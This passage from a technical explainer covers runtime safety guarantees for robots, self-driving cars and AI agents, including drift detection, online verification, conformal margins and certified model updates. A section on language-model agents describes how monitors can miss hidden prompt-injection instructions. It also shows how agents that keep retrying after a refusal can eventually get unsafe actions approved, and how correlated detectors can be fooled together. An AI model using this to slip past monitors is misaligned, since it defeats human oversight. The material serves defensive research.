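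The limit on false alarms must cover the monitor's whole lifetime. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, warn that the errors allowed by single-step guarantees add up over time. A daily check with a false-alarm probability of 0.001 produces a false alarm about once every three years.

The figure of 167 missions also assumes that monitoring starts when the rate changes. After 500 normal missions, the score has typically fallen so low that it needs another 300 missions to recover. Engineers can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1, but this causes more false alarms over the years.

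### Why slow and rare changes are hard to detect

Smaller increases take far longer to detect, even if the maker tunes the score to exactly the right rate:

| New violation rate (previously 1%) | Missions until an alarm | Violations by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 167 | 8 |
| 2% | about 1,800 | 35 |
| 1.5% | about 6,300 | 95 |
| 1.1% | about 141,000 | 1,550 |

Nobody knows the new rate in advance, and a wrong guess can leave a real change undetected. A score tuned to 5 per cent tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 2.5 per cent. An opponent could therefore double the violation rate, to 2 per cent of missions, and probably never trigger the alarm. Running several scores tuned to different rates reduces this risk. But if the maker regularly recalculates the normal rate from recent data, an opponent who adapts slowly can also shift what counts as normal.

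An opponent who waits for one valuable opportunity is even harder to detect. That opponent's single violation raises the score only from 1 to 5, far below the alarm level, and the damage has already happened by then. Counting violations can't protect against such an opponent, so the maker needs a guarantee that holds for every encounter.

The maker can often count a warning sign instead of the harm itself. If people start testing the robot's brakes and the share of missions with an emergency stop rises from 10 to 50 per cent, a score tuned to that change raises an alarm after about 14 missions. This works only for harm that has a visible warning sign, and an opponent who knows which sign the monitor counts will try to avoid producing it.

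### A limit that no filter can escape

Suppose the robot is waiting behind a parked van. It can safely move off if the pavement beyond is empty, but not if a child is about to run out from behind the van. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how well any filter can make this choice when the sensors can't fully distinguish the two situations.

Let δ be the total variation distance between the sensor data in the two situations. Let α be the probability that the filter approves an unsafe action when the child is there, and β the probability that it blocks the robot when the pavement is empty. The second theorem in the paper states that

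α + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof starts with the empty pavement, where the filter approves with probability 1 − β. The filter's decision depends only on the sensor data, so its approval rate can differ by at most δ between the two situations. It must therefore wrongly approve with probability at least 1 − β − δ when the child is there.

If δ is 0.1 and the maker accepts an α of 0.01, β is at least 0.89, so the filter will block the robot at least 89 per cent of the time when the way is clear. A better algorithm can't lower that rate with the same data, but a higher camera that sees past the van could.

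Partly observed systems can still be safe. Designers can exclude the dangerous situation in advance, for instance with a fence, or allow only actions that are safe whether or not it occurs, such as creeping forward slowly enough to stop. But they can't expect a filter to resolve an ambiguity that the data leave open.

The hidden fact can also be something another agent has learned. A teenager who knows that the robot always brakes may walk exactly like everyone else until he steps in front of it. Until then δ is close to zero, so a filter that reliably protects him has to restrict the robot around everyone who walks like him. The maker therefore again needs a worst-case guarantee, with its drawbacks, against an opponent who imitates normal behaviour.

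### Monitoring an AI agent

ModelPlex cannot derive a monitor for AI agents that search files, run programs and write code, because these agents have no equations of motion. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) therefore proposes a monitor that learns a model of the agent while the agent works.

AgentGuard records each step as a transition from one state to another through an action. A program that repairs software might move from "collect information" to "try to fix the bug" after searching the code. AgentGuard counts how often each action leads from one state to another and uses these frequencies as the probabilities in a Markov decision process. A program called a model checker then uses this model to calculate quantities such as the highest achievable chance of success or the expected number of steps left. If a result crosses a threshold the developer set, AgentGuard can alert a person or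 trigger an automatic response.

Koohestani applied a prototype monitor to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs using 14 tools. A very high expected number of remaining steps, for example, suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop and that it may be best to stop it. The paper shows that the method is feasible but doesn't measure how quickly or reliably the monitor detects a change in behaviour.

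ModelPlex compares the world with a fixed model and raises an alarm when the two differ. AgentGuard updates its model instead, so a change in behaviour matters only if it pushes a calculated risk across a threshold. This helps against slow drift, because the threshold stays where the developer set it. But estimates based on plain frequencies respond slowly. If the agent chose a code search in 750 of its first 1,000 decisions and in only 25 of the next 100, the estimated probability of a code search is still 70 per cent. Koohestani suggests using algorithms designed for changing environments. Giving recent steps more weight would shorten the delay but make the estimates noisier.

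Developers also have to define the states by hand. An agent reading an ordinary file and one reading a file with an attacker's hidden instructions might both be in the state "collect information", and the model would treat them alike. AgentGuard analyses the steps periodically in the background, so the agent may have moved on before a result arrives. That is soon enough to stop a wasteful run, but may be too late to stop the agent from deleting a database. Preventing that requires checking the command before it runs, as a controller monitor does.

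*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes another probabilistic monitor for language-model agents. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the monitor learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses statistical error bounds to issue its warnings. Such bounds usually require future runs to resemble the recorded ones, an assumption that fails when the agent or its surroundings change.

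Checking each command in advance has a weakness, because agents often try again after a refusal. Wan and colleagues consider a check that wrongly approves 5 per cent of unsafe actions. If its errors are independent, an agent that proposes ten unsafe actions has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one approved, and an agent that proposes fifty has a 92 per cent chance. They recommend certifying a set of permitted actions at once, with a single limit on the probability that the set contains anything unsafe. That limit holds however many attempts the agent makes, even if somebody replaces it with a hostile one.

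Detectors can also fail together. Suppose a private document leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 2 per cent of such documents. If their errors are independent, 0.04 per cent of documents leak, but if they miss the same ones, 2 per cent do. An attacker will look for documents that fool both. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold however the detectors' errors are correlated. In benchmarks for agents that use tools and command lines, their method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods.

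### Does the fallback survive the change?

A fallback's safety proof also depends on assumptions, and the event that triggers the alarm may have broken those too. The delivery robot's fallback failed against the running pedestrian because the maker had assumed a maximum pedestrian speed of 1.5 m/s when calculating when braking must begin.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) state the assumptions behind their safety guarantee. Their fallback brakes a self-driving car when a laser scanner detects an obstacle that the learned software has missed. In a simulator, the car hit an obstacle in its lane in all ten runs without the fallback and in none of the ten runs with it. The guarantee requires that the brakes and sensors work and that obstacles either stand still or move away from the car. The researchers describe crossing or hostile road users as an open problem.

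The same paper shows how a monitor can safely use some unverified information. The original safety layer also braked for obstacles in the next lane, and the car finished only one run in ten. When the layer could use the learned software's lane detection, the car finished seven in ten. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles as long as lane detection works and doesn't depend on obstacle detection. They rule out using any component that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because a single fault could disable both the detector and its backup.

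Wan and colleagues' guarantee is limited in a similar way. It holds however the controller changes, but only if the world responds to the machine's actions as assumed. If pedestrians change their behaviour, somebody has to check the fallback's certificate again.

For the delivery robot, the value of braking to a stop depends on what has changed:

| Change | Effect of braking to a stop |
|---|---|
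| The learned controller makes worse decisions | Still protects people |
| A jogger approaches from ten metres away | Still protects people |
| Somebody three metres away starts to run at the robot | May come too late |
| The brakes weaken | Comes too late at the old clearance |
| People stop the robot to open its food compartment | Prevents a collision but makes theft easier |

A maker can also have the system respond to an early alarm by switching to a state that needs weaker assumptions. If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s when it detects the first jogger, it needs only 2.55 metres of clearance by the distance formula, even from somebody sprinting at 6 m/s. That is less than the 3.03 metres it needed at full speed among people who only walked.

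## Can a guarantee be renewed as fast as the surroundings react?

A guarantee that allows for more kinds of behaviour lasts longer but requires the robot to have more room. Shortening the guarantee eases this conflict. People can't get far in a second or two, so a proof covering only the next few seconds can allow for nearly everything they might do, but it has to be renewed before it runs out.

### A new proof at every planning step

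Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, apply this idea to cars. Checking every traffic situation in advance is hopeless. With ten other road users, five lanes and only 20 possible values for each quantity, they count about 10⁸² situations. Their safety layer therefore checks each planned movement while the car is driving. It repeats four steps in every planning cycle:

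1. It predicts every place that each road user could occupy over the next few seconds.
2. It takes the first part of the movement that the planning software wants and appends a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving onto the hard shoulder.
3. It checks that the car can never be in a place that somebody else could occupy at the same moment, even with sensor noise and imperfect steering.
4. If the check succeeds, the car drives the first part. If no combination passes, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous cycle.

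The predicted regions grow quickly. A vehicle that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction may, after one second, be anywhere within 4 metres of where it would have been at constant velocity. The radius grows to 36 metres after three seconds and 100 metres after five. To keep these regions from covering the whole road, Pek and colleagues assume that other vehicles obey certain traffic rules, under which they don't reverse, don't accelerate beyond a set speed, and change only into lanes that run in the same direction. In their examples, they predict four or five seconds ahead.

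*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) summarises the proof by induction that the car stays safe. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre. In each cycle it either finds a new plan that also ends in a verified fail-safe manoeuvre, or it carries out the old manoeuvre. The old manoeuvre remains safe because the earlier check covered everything other agents could lawfully do until it ends, so the car is always following a verified plan.

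Safety therefore never depends on the next renewal succeeding. If a renewal fails, the vehicle makes a stop that is uncomfortable for the passengers. In Pek and colleagues' two examples, the calculations took 14 and 16 milliseconds. A separate memory holds the last verified manoeuvre in case the computer breaks down.

As with the passive-safety proof, this argument holds however people change their habits within the assumed limits, but here each renewal starts from everyone's current position.

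Renewing a guarantee doesn't correct the limits it assumes on how others move, though, even if the calculation is repeated a hundred times a second. In their examples, Pek and colleagues assume that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, a person standing at the kerb would need 2.3 seconds to reach a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, but most people reach it within a step or two.

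When a road user breaks one of the assumed rules, the software stops applying that rule to them and predicts that they could occupy a larger region. But it checked the current fail-safe manoeuvre against the earlier, smaller region. If an oncoming driver suddenly crosses the centre line, the manoeuvre may lead through the space that the driver is about to enter.

The guarantee also needs an assumption about road users the sensors can't see. Orzechowski and colleagues assume that a vehicle is just out of sight wherever a lane leads from a hidden area into the car's field of view. This vehicle could be travelling at any speed up to a realistic maximum, for example 110 per cent of the speed limit. The car therefore approaches a blind corner slowly enough to stop for such a vehicle, even though there probably isn't one.

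### Tests on recorded traffic and with a language model

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) tested such a safety layer on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. Its goal, which they call *legal safety*, is that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The car carried out only safe movements, even when its planning software ignored all other road users. According to *The accident preventers*, a news release from the Technical University of Munich, the test environment used data from test drives in the city, and the safety layer did not make the car drive worse. However, recorded traffic can't show how drivers would treat such a car once they got used to it.

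The layer can also supervise a language model, because it checks movements regardless of what produced them. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a system that gives a language model a written account of the traffic and asks for a ranked list of driving actions. Each action combines a change of speed with a choice of lane, such as "accelerate, right lane". The software translates the action into a logical formula and calculates which positions the car could reach without hitting anybody while carrying it out. If no such position remains at some moment within the look-ahead, the software rejects the action and tries the next one. If none passes, the car carries out a fail-safe plan.

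In one example, a car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s with the command "drive faster". OpenAI's GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right lane. The check rejected this because after 2.4 seconds every reachable position overlapped with the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. The second suggestion also failed, but the third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed. When the researchers added three German traffic rules to the check, the third suggestion failed too. The car was already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, so it stopped.

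Lin and colleagues then compared several versions with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, in a motorway simulator:

| Version | Runs without a collision | Steps with a fail-safe action |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | none available |
| SanDRA, most likely movements of others | 73–83% | about 7% |
| SanDRA, most likely movements, with traffic rules | 97–100% | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, all possible movements | 100% | 4–8% |
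| SanDRA, all possible movements, with traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% |

The ranges cover three traffic settings. Checking against the most likely movements left many collisions, because other drivers sometimes made less likely movements. Checking against all possible movements eliminated the collisions and, without the traffic rules, only slightly reduced the distance the car travelled in light traffic. With the rules, the car braked far more often, mainly because most simulations started it too close to the vehicle in front. Each setting had only ten starting situations, which the researchers ran three times. The perfect scores alone would therefore be weak evidence, but they carry more weight because a proof predicts them.

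A safety proof can be renewed fast enough for traffic even when the system it covers responds too slowly, provided that the fail-safe plan doesn't wait for the language model. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, during which a car at 7.7 m/s travels 43 metres. A much smaller model, running on a desktop computer instead of in the cloud, took 0.67 seconds. The safety check took 0.033 seconds.

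### Proofs with symbolic bounds

A maker can also prove a theorem once, with a symbol in place of a number, and insert the number later. For example, the proof of the delivery robot's distance formula holds for any maximum pedestrian speed V, so the maker can change V from 1.5 m/s to 2.5 m/s without a new proof.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, turn this into a method for software that learns about its surroundings during operation. In one example, a train must stop before a given point, although nobody knows exactly how quickly it slows when the driver brakes. The proof, which a theorem prover completes before the train departs, uses a symbol b for the deceleration that the train is certain to achieve. At speed v, the train needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If it is travelling at 20 m/s and b is 0.5 m/s², it must start braking 400 metres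 before the point. Once measurements show that b is at least 0.8 m/s², 250 metres are enough, without a new proof.

Feng and colleagues only tighten bounds, and they require proof that a tighter bound never turns a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one. Loosening a bound can make a safe state unsafe. If the delivery robot is 3.03 metres from a pedestrian when its maker raises V to 2.5 m/s, the required distance rises to 4.18 metres. The theorem is still correct, but the robot no longer meets its condition.

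Tightening a bound without ever loosening it suits quantities that stay the same while the software learns about them, such as the slope of a railway track. People's habits can change in either direction, so a bound on them may need loosening. A maker who expects to loosen a bound has to keep enough spare clearance for the change or make it while the robot is standing still.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

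Safety margins based on physical limits and traffic rules are large, so many designers would rather derive a margin from how people usually behave. Conformal prediction, which Lindemann and colleagues use in their planner, does this with very few assumptions.

Suppose a maker has recorded encounters with 99 pedestrians and noted the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each. To get a margin that holds with 90 per cent probability, the maker sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest. In general, with N recordings and a failure probability α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

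The next pedestrian brings the number of errors to 100. If every order of these errors is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any rank. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin. This holds even when the predictions are bad, but the margin is then large.

The condition that every order is equally likely is called *exchangeability*. Independent draws from an unchanging distribution satisfy it. Changing the robot's policy generally breaks it, because the first 99 people met the old policy and the next one meets the new policy. If the robot now drives faster and everybody steps further aside, the new error may well rank 100th.

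A safety margin can fail every time even if behaviour changes only slightly. Suppose everyone used to stray exactly 50 centimetres from the prediction and now strays 55. The total variation distance between the old and new behaviour is 1, so the drift bound allows the margin to fail every time, and a 50-centimetre margin would. Widening the margin by 5 centimetres would fix this, so it makes more sense here to measure the reaction in metres than in probabilities.

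### Adding a margin for the reaction to the next policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do this with a car that works in episodes. In each episode, the car follows one policy, which keeps it clear of a circle of radius r around each pedestrian's predicted position. The new recordings give a radius q, which would be right if the policy stayed the same. But a different radius changes the policy, and pedestrians react to the new policy.

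Let κ be the largest distance, in metres, by which people's paths can shift when the radius changes by one metre. The next radius r′ then has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

The unknown r′ is on both sides because a larger change in the radius provokes a larger reaction. If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)  if q ≤ r

r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ)  if q > r

Suppose κ = 0.2, the cautious first radius is 2.0 metres, and the recordings show that 0.8 metres would have been enough. The next radius is then (0.8 + 0.4)/1.2 = 1.0 metre. If the maker adopted 0.8 metres instead, the radius would shrink by 1.2 metres. People might react by moving another 24 centimetres, and the margin could be too small on the first day.

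Suppose the radius is now 1.0 metre and new recordings show that 1.1 metres is necessary. The next radius is (1.1 − 0.2)/0.8 = 1.125 metres. The extra 2.5 centimetres cover the reaction to the 12.5-centimetre increase.

The method needs a first policy that is already safe, which usually means starting with a very large radius. Each later episode has its own guarantee that, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the recordings, the next policy keeps its distance with probability at least 1 − α. The case studies used α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

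In the first study, a simulated car drove past a pedestrian who moved away from it, a reaction left out of the prediction by design. Each episode had 1,000 runs. The radius of the predicted circle shrank and settled near 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian stayed within the circle in at least 90 per cent of runs, as the guarantee required. In a version that recalibrated without the extra margin, the pedestrian almost always left the circle in the early episodes, and the circle became valid only once its radius had stopped changing. Two versions that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage also fell to nearly zero.

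These failures show that the guarantee no longer assured safety, but they don't necessarily involve a collision. For example, a pedestrian who leaves the circle by stepping away from the car is in less danger than predicted.

In the second study, one quadcopter flew among five others, and its radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one episode and 1.02 after five. This time every version avoided all collisions, including those without the extra margin. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in a group where everybody did so, and they hardly reacted to the change in policy. The new method's advantage was a smaller radius and faster progress towards the goal.

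### Repeating until nothing changes

Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration with each new controller instead of adding extra margin for the surroundings' reaction. They expect the margin and the behaviour to become consistent after a few rounds.

They prove that this happens under a *contraction condition*. One constant limits how much the margin changes when people's paths shift by a metre on average. Another limits how much the paths shift when the margin changes by a metre. If their product is below 1, every round reduces the disagreement. With a product of 0.5, a disagreement of one metre falls below one centimetre after seven rounds.

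The guarantee applies to the controller at the end of this process. Here is what happened on the way in a simulation with two vehicles, one of which used the method:

| Round | Runs with a collision | Predictions outside the margin | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no margin) | 42.5% | not applicable | 57.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 16.6% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 12.3% | 93.5% |
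| 4 | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |

A run was successful if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. The first margin was far too wide for a target that allowed up to 15 per cent of predictions to fall outside it. The second was too narrow, and 13 of 200 runs ended in a collision. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a street the vehicle would have become more dangerous between the first and second rounds. The margin that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add is meant to prevent that.

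Binny and Dixit report that their framework raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. This matches the relative gain in the test with three vehicles, where success rose by 8.5 percentage points, from 88.5 to 97 per cent. In that test, the true position lay outside the single calibration's margin in 40 per cent of cases, against a target of 10 per cent. With two vehicles, the single calibration was too cautious. It caused no collisions, but the vehicle sometimes waited forever.

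The version with the best results also retrained its prediction model in every round. The version that only recalculated the margin succeeded in 87.5 per cent of the three-vehicle runs, slightly less often than the single calibration. When the researchers let it continue after the fourth round, its margins began to change again, so it had stopped near an unstable point.

The idea of repeating until nothing changes comes from *performative prediction*, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues published in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. If a navigation app forecasts a traffic jam, drivers avoid the road and the jam may never form. The developer can keep retraining the app on the new traffic until its forecasts match what drivers do. A match means only that the forecasts no longer cause a change, and they may still send every driver past a school.

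### What both methods assume about people

Both methods assume that people react but don't learn. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a pedestrian's next position as an unknown function of the current positions, the car's action and some random intention. This function stays the same in every episode, so if the car returns to an old policy, the modelled pedestrian returns to the old behaviour, but a teenager who has found out that the car always brakes would not.

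The function also has to be smooth, so that a small change in the car's movement causes a limited change in the pedestrian's. The pedestrian who starts stepping out once the robot brakes more than 99 per cent of the time violates this condition, because his behaviour jumps at that threshold and no finite κ can bound the change.

A designer could allow for slow learning by adding a term d for the distance in metres that people's paths may also drift between episodes for any other reason. The next radius then has to satisfy r′ ≥ q + d + κ·|r′ − r|. In the first example, a d of up to 10 centimetres raises the new radius from 1.0 to about 1.08 metres. This increase is small, but the designer has to know the limit on d before the drift happens, and neither paper gives a method for finding it.

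Even κ is hard to establish. The proven upper limit grows exponentially with the length of the encounter, because small differences between two paths can build up. If a difference can grow by 5 per cent at each step, one factor in the limit is about 13 for ten steps and 209 for fifty. A κ calculated from this limit would usually be far above 1, so the update formulas would not apply. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the reaction from data instead, which adds another chance of error.

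The proof that the radius settles down holds only if κ is below 1/3. In the worst case, each episode multiplies the distance from the final radius by 2κ/(1 − κ). This factor is 0.5 for κ = 0.2, but 3 for κ = 0.6, the value used in the quadcopter study, so the proof doesn't cover that study.

The quadcopter's radius settled anyway, which may have been because the study began with the largest radius allowed. In the proof, the factor is only 2κ/(1 + κ) while the radius is shrinking, or 0.75 for κ = 0.6. A maker would worry more about people starting to stray further, so that the radius has to grow. Each episode's safety guarantee needs only κ < 1, so the missing proof of convergence matters more for the robot's usefulness than for its safety. The radius could keep swinging, or grow until the robot can't move.

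### How many encounters each renewal takes

Renewing a guarantee by conformal prediction means waiting for new recordings. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day could collect the car study's 1,000 runs per episode in one day, if each trip supplied one run. A robot that makes twenty trips a day would need fifty days, and by then a commuter who meets it twice a day would have met it a hundred times.

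A stricter guarantee takes longer to renew. The correction that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use for limited data works only if the number of runs exceeds ln(1/δ)/(2α²). With δ = 0.05, that is 150 runs for an α of 10 per cent but about 15,000 for an α of 1 per cent, or fifteen days for the fleet. Binny and Dixit use a sharper formula, which would need only 299 runs for the same 1 per cent guarantee. But the maker would then have to use the largest of the 299 errors as the margin, so a single unusual encounter could determine it.

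The runs must also be independent. Twenty encounters with the same commuter provide less evidence about the public than encounters with twenty strangers, so collecting enough evidence takes longer than it would if every run counted fully.

The safety layer of Pek and colleagues renews its proof within milliseconds because it needs only the current positions of the other agents. Conformal methods take longer because they need a new sample of behaviour, which can't be collected until enough people have shown the new habit. If a popular video changes how people in a district behave in one evening, the fleet's margin will be out of date for at least part of the next day.

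### The confidence budget

Repeated renewal also lowers confidence that all the guarantees hold. In the case studies, each episode has a 5 per cent allowance for misleading recordings. Over twenty episodes, these allowances add up to 100 per cent, so adding them gives no guarantee about all twenty together. Because every episode uses new recordings, one can multiply the 95 per cent confidence levels instead, but 0.95²⁰ is only 36 per cent. A maker who renews daily would reach twenty episodes in less than three weeks.

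If the maker knows there will be twenty episodes, it can give each an allowance of 0.25 per cent, which keeps the total at 5 per cent. By the formula above, this takes twice as many runs, because ln 400 is twice ln 20.

If the renewals have no fixed end, the allowances have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. The maker could give episode number j an allowance of 3 per cent divided by j², and the total would never exceed 5 per cent. After a year of daily renewals, the next renewal would need about five times as many runs as a single renewal with a 5 per cent allowance. Halving the allowance every day would also keep the total finite, but a renewal at the end of the year would then need about 85 times as many runs.

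Feng and colleagues build such a budget into their software. The budget starts as the total probability of failure the designer will tolerate, for example one in a million, and each new estimate uses up part of it. When too little is left, the software skips the update. The train then keeps its last bound, which is still valid because the underlying quantity hasn't changed. But if a maker's margin depends on people's habits, the old margin may be wrong by the time the budget runs out.

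They also forbid the software to choose which measurements to use after seeing their values, or to use a measurement again in a later control cycle. Without these rules, it could keep measuring until it got a favourable result. Similarly, if a maker repeats a calibration until the margin is small enough for punctual deliveries, the calculated confidence no longer holds.

### Guarantees about long-run averages

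*Adaptive conformal prediction* avoids the problem of exchangeability in another way. In a simple version with a 10 per cent target, the margin grows by 9 centimetres after every miss and shrinks by 1 centimetre after every success, so nine successes offset one miss. As long as the margin stays within fixed limits, the share of misses approaches 10 per cent over time. This holds whatever people do, even if they learn or try to cause misses, and it needs neither κ nor a batch of a thousand runs.

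However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average, not the next encounter or any particular week, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues reject adaptive methods for this reason. A robot that has gone months without a miss has been shrinking its margin all that time, and somebody who has watched it can wait until the margin is small. A target of 10 per cent allows a hundred misses in a thousand encounters, and many of them could happen on one afternoon outside one school while the long-run average still met the target.

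## Does a guarantee survive the system's own learning?

When pedestrians change their habits, the maker of a delivery robot may want to retrain the robot's controller as well as recalculate its margins. Updating a system after deployment is called *continual learning*. It creates a problem for any proof about a neural network, because such a proof is about a particular set of numbers, the network's weights.

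Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose a neuron has 256 inputs between 0 and 1, and retraining moves every weight by 0.001. The sum can then shift by up to 0.256, and later layers can amplify the shift. If the robot's network scored "brake" at 2.1 and "drive on" at 2.0 before retraining, the robot may now drive on. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that new weights can affect the vast majority of the constraints a verifier works with, and that even small changes can switch neurons on or off. The retrained network may well be safe, but nobody has proved this for the new weights.

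### Keeping every update inside a certified region

A maker can work out in advance how far the weights may move before the guarantee fails. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, do this for a program that has learned one task safely and must now learn another:

1. Engineers supply a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to harm in the next step. The software lists every situation in which at least one action is unsafe.
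2. Around each weight's current value, the software finds a range such that every network with all its weights in these ranges chooses a safe action in every listed situation. It makes the ranges as wide as it can.
3. The program trains on the new task. After every training step, the software moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

The weight ranges contain infinitely many networks, so the software can't check each one and calculates with the ranges themselves. If a neuron's inputs are 1 and 2, and its weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and between −0.6 and −0.4, its sum lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The software passes this range on to the next layer. The final ranges may be wider than necessary, but they include every output these networks can produce, so the proof is valid.

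The network gives each action a probability and takes the most probable one. If m actions are safe, the proof requires their combined probability to be above m/(m + 1). With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds, so at least one of them must have a probability above one third. The unsafe actions together have less than one third, so the network takes a safe action.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid that a program must cross without falling into holes in the ice. The program learned one lake and then another with the holes in different places. They compared their method with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation, a *regularisation* method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task. The table shows the programs' average results over ten repetitions when they returned to the first lake.

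| Training on the second lake | Dangerous squares with a safe choice | Runs without an unsafe move | Average reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

All three methods learned the second lake perfectly. Unrestricted training undid safe behaviour on only 12 per cent of the dangerous squares, but 90 per cent of runs then included an unsafe move. Adding a penalty helped, though a strong enough reward on the new task can outweigh it. The third method avoids this problem by keeping each weight within a range, whatever the reward.

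In a second game, the program collects apples and avoids poisoned ones. After training with either of the other methods, it stopped making the safe choice in 7 per cent of dangerous situations, though none of the test runs went wrong. With SafeAdapt, the region preserved the safe choice in all of these situations, but the program's score on the original task still fell from 1.96 to 0.91.

On grids this small, a developer could also quickly check the retrained network on every dangerous square. The region's advantage is that it prevents training from producing a network that fails the check.

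### What the region does not cover

The certificate covers only the first lake. It doesn't stop the program from walking into a hole on the second, where the program learned to avoid holes by trial and error. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the region contains any policy that reaches the goal.

SafeAdapt needs a finite list of situations. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes the method it builds on, which also works when nobody can list every input. That method guarantees average accuracy over the data distribution of the earlier task, estimated from a sample. With 10,000 independent examples, the developer must subtract about 1.2 percentage points from the accuracy measured on the sample to get a bound that holds with 95 per cent confidence. The average can hide harm concentrated in one group. If messages in one dialect make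 up 2 per cent of the data, an updated hate-speech filter could misjudge all of them and lose only two percentage points of accuracy.

Size is also an obstacle, because the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer and the early layers of a deep network may get almost no room to change. For ResNet18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million weights, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restricted later updates to the final layer, which has only a few thousand. In their tests with language models, they left the models unchanged and certified a single layer that classified the models' output.

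### Reusing the old proof

A maker can instead let training run freely and test the result before installing it. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes such a test for controllers. The guarantee holds for any controller that passes, however it was trained, because the test depends only on the finished weights. If a controller fails, training can resume with a penalty that pushes it towards passing.

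A full check may take too long to repeat after every update. *Incremental verification* saves time by reusing work from the previous check. Many verifiers first calculate rough bounds on a network's output. If these don't rule out a violation, the verifier picks a neuron and tightens the bounds by examining the cases where it is on and off separately. The verifier keeps splitting cases this way until it has proved every case or found a violation, and the splits form a tree.

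Changing the weights invalidates the old bounds, but the old splits are often still useful. A tool called Ivan starts with the final cases of the old tree and skips the steps that led to them. Olive, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, also begins with the cases most likely to contain a violation, so a bad update fails quickly. Both tools check all the cases with the new weights before they accept a network, so a misleading old tree can waste time but can't lead to a false proof.

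Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on image-recognition networks with 512 to 6,756 neurons, which they altered by setting some weights to zero or by rounding the weights. Olive was on average 1.7 to 7.5 times as fast as a standard verifier that started afresh on 13 of the 15 altered networks, and about 15 and 35 times as fast on the other two. Most of its advantage over Ivan came from networks that violated the property. Each test covered only small changes to a single image, which is much less than everything a robot might see.

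Reuse speeds up verification only when the networks are similar enough. On two of the larger networks, it made verification two to three times as fast when the alteration removed up to 3 per cent of the weights. At 7 per cent, reuse was 8 to 14 times slower than starting afresh. Developers can't easily predict whether reuse will help with a particular update, but they could run both checks in parallel and use whichever finishes first.

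Retraining usually changes many weights slightly instead of deleting a few, so rounding is the closer comparison. With rounded weights, Olive was two to three times as fast on the two smallest networks. Zhang and colleagues didn't try rounding on the larger networks because it can change their behaviour considerably.

Other methods reuse work when the network stays the same and the question changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores combinations of switched-on and switched-off neurons that the verifier has already ruled out. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast in a test on spacecraft docking. The stored combinations remain valid only if the new question covers a subset of the old inputs, so they would not help a maker who must now allow for faster pedestrians.

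Sometimes a guarantee can be repaired without full retraining. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) deals with barrier certificates, functions which show that a system can't pass from safe states to unsafe ones. The method first adjusts only the certificate's last layer, which computers can do quickly. If that fails, it adjusts the controller too, and it retrains both for the new conditions only as a last resort. The update can be even simpler when a new part joins a larger system. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) keeps the existing controllers and trains only the addition.

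### A filter outside the learner

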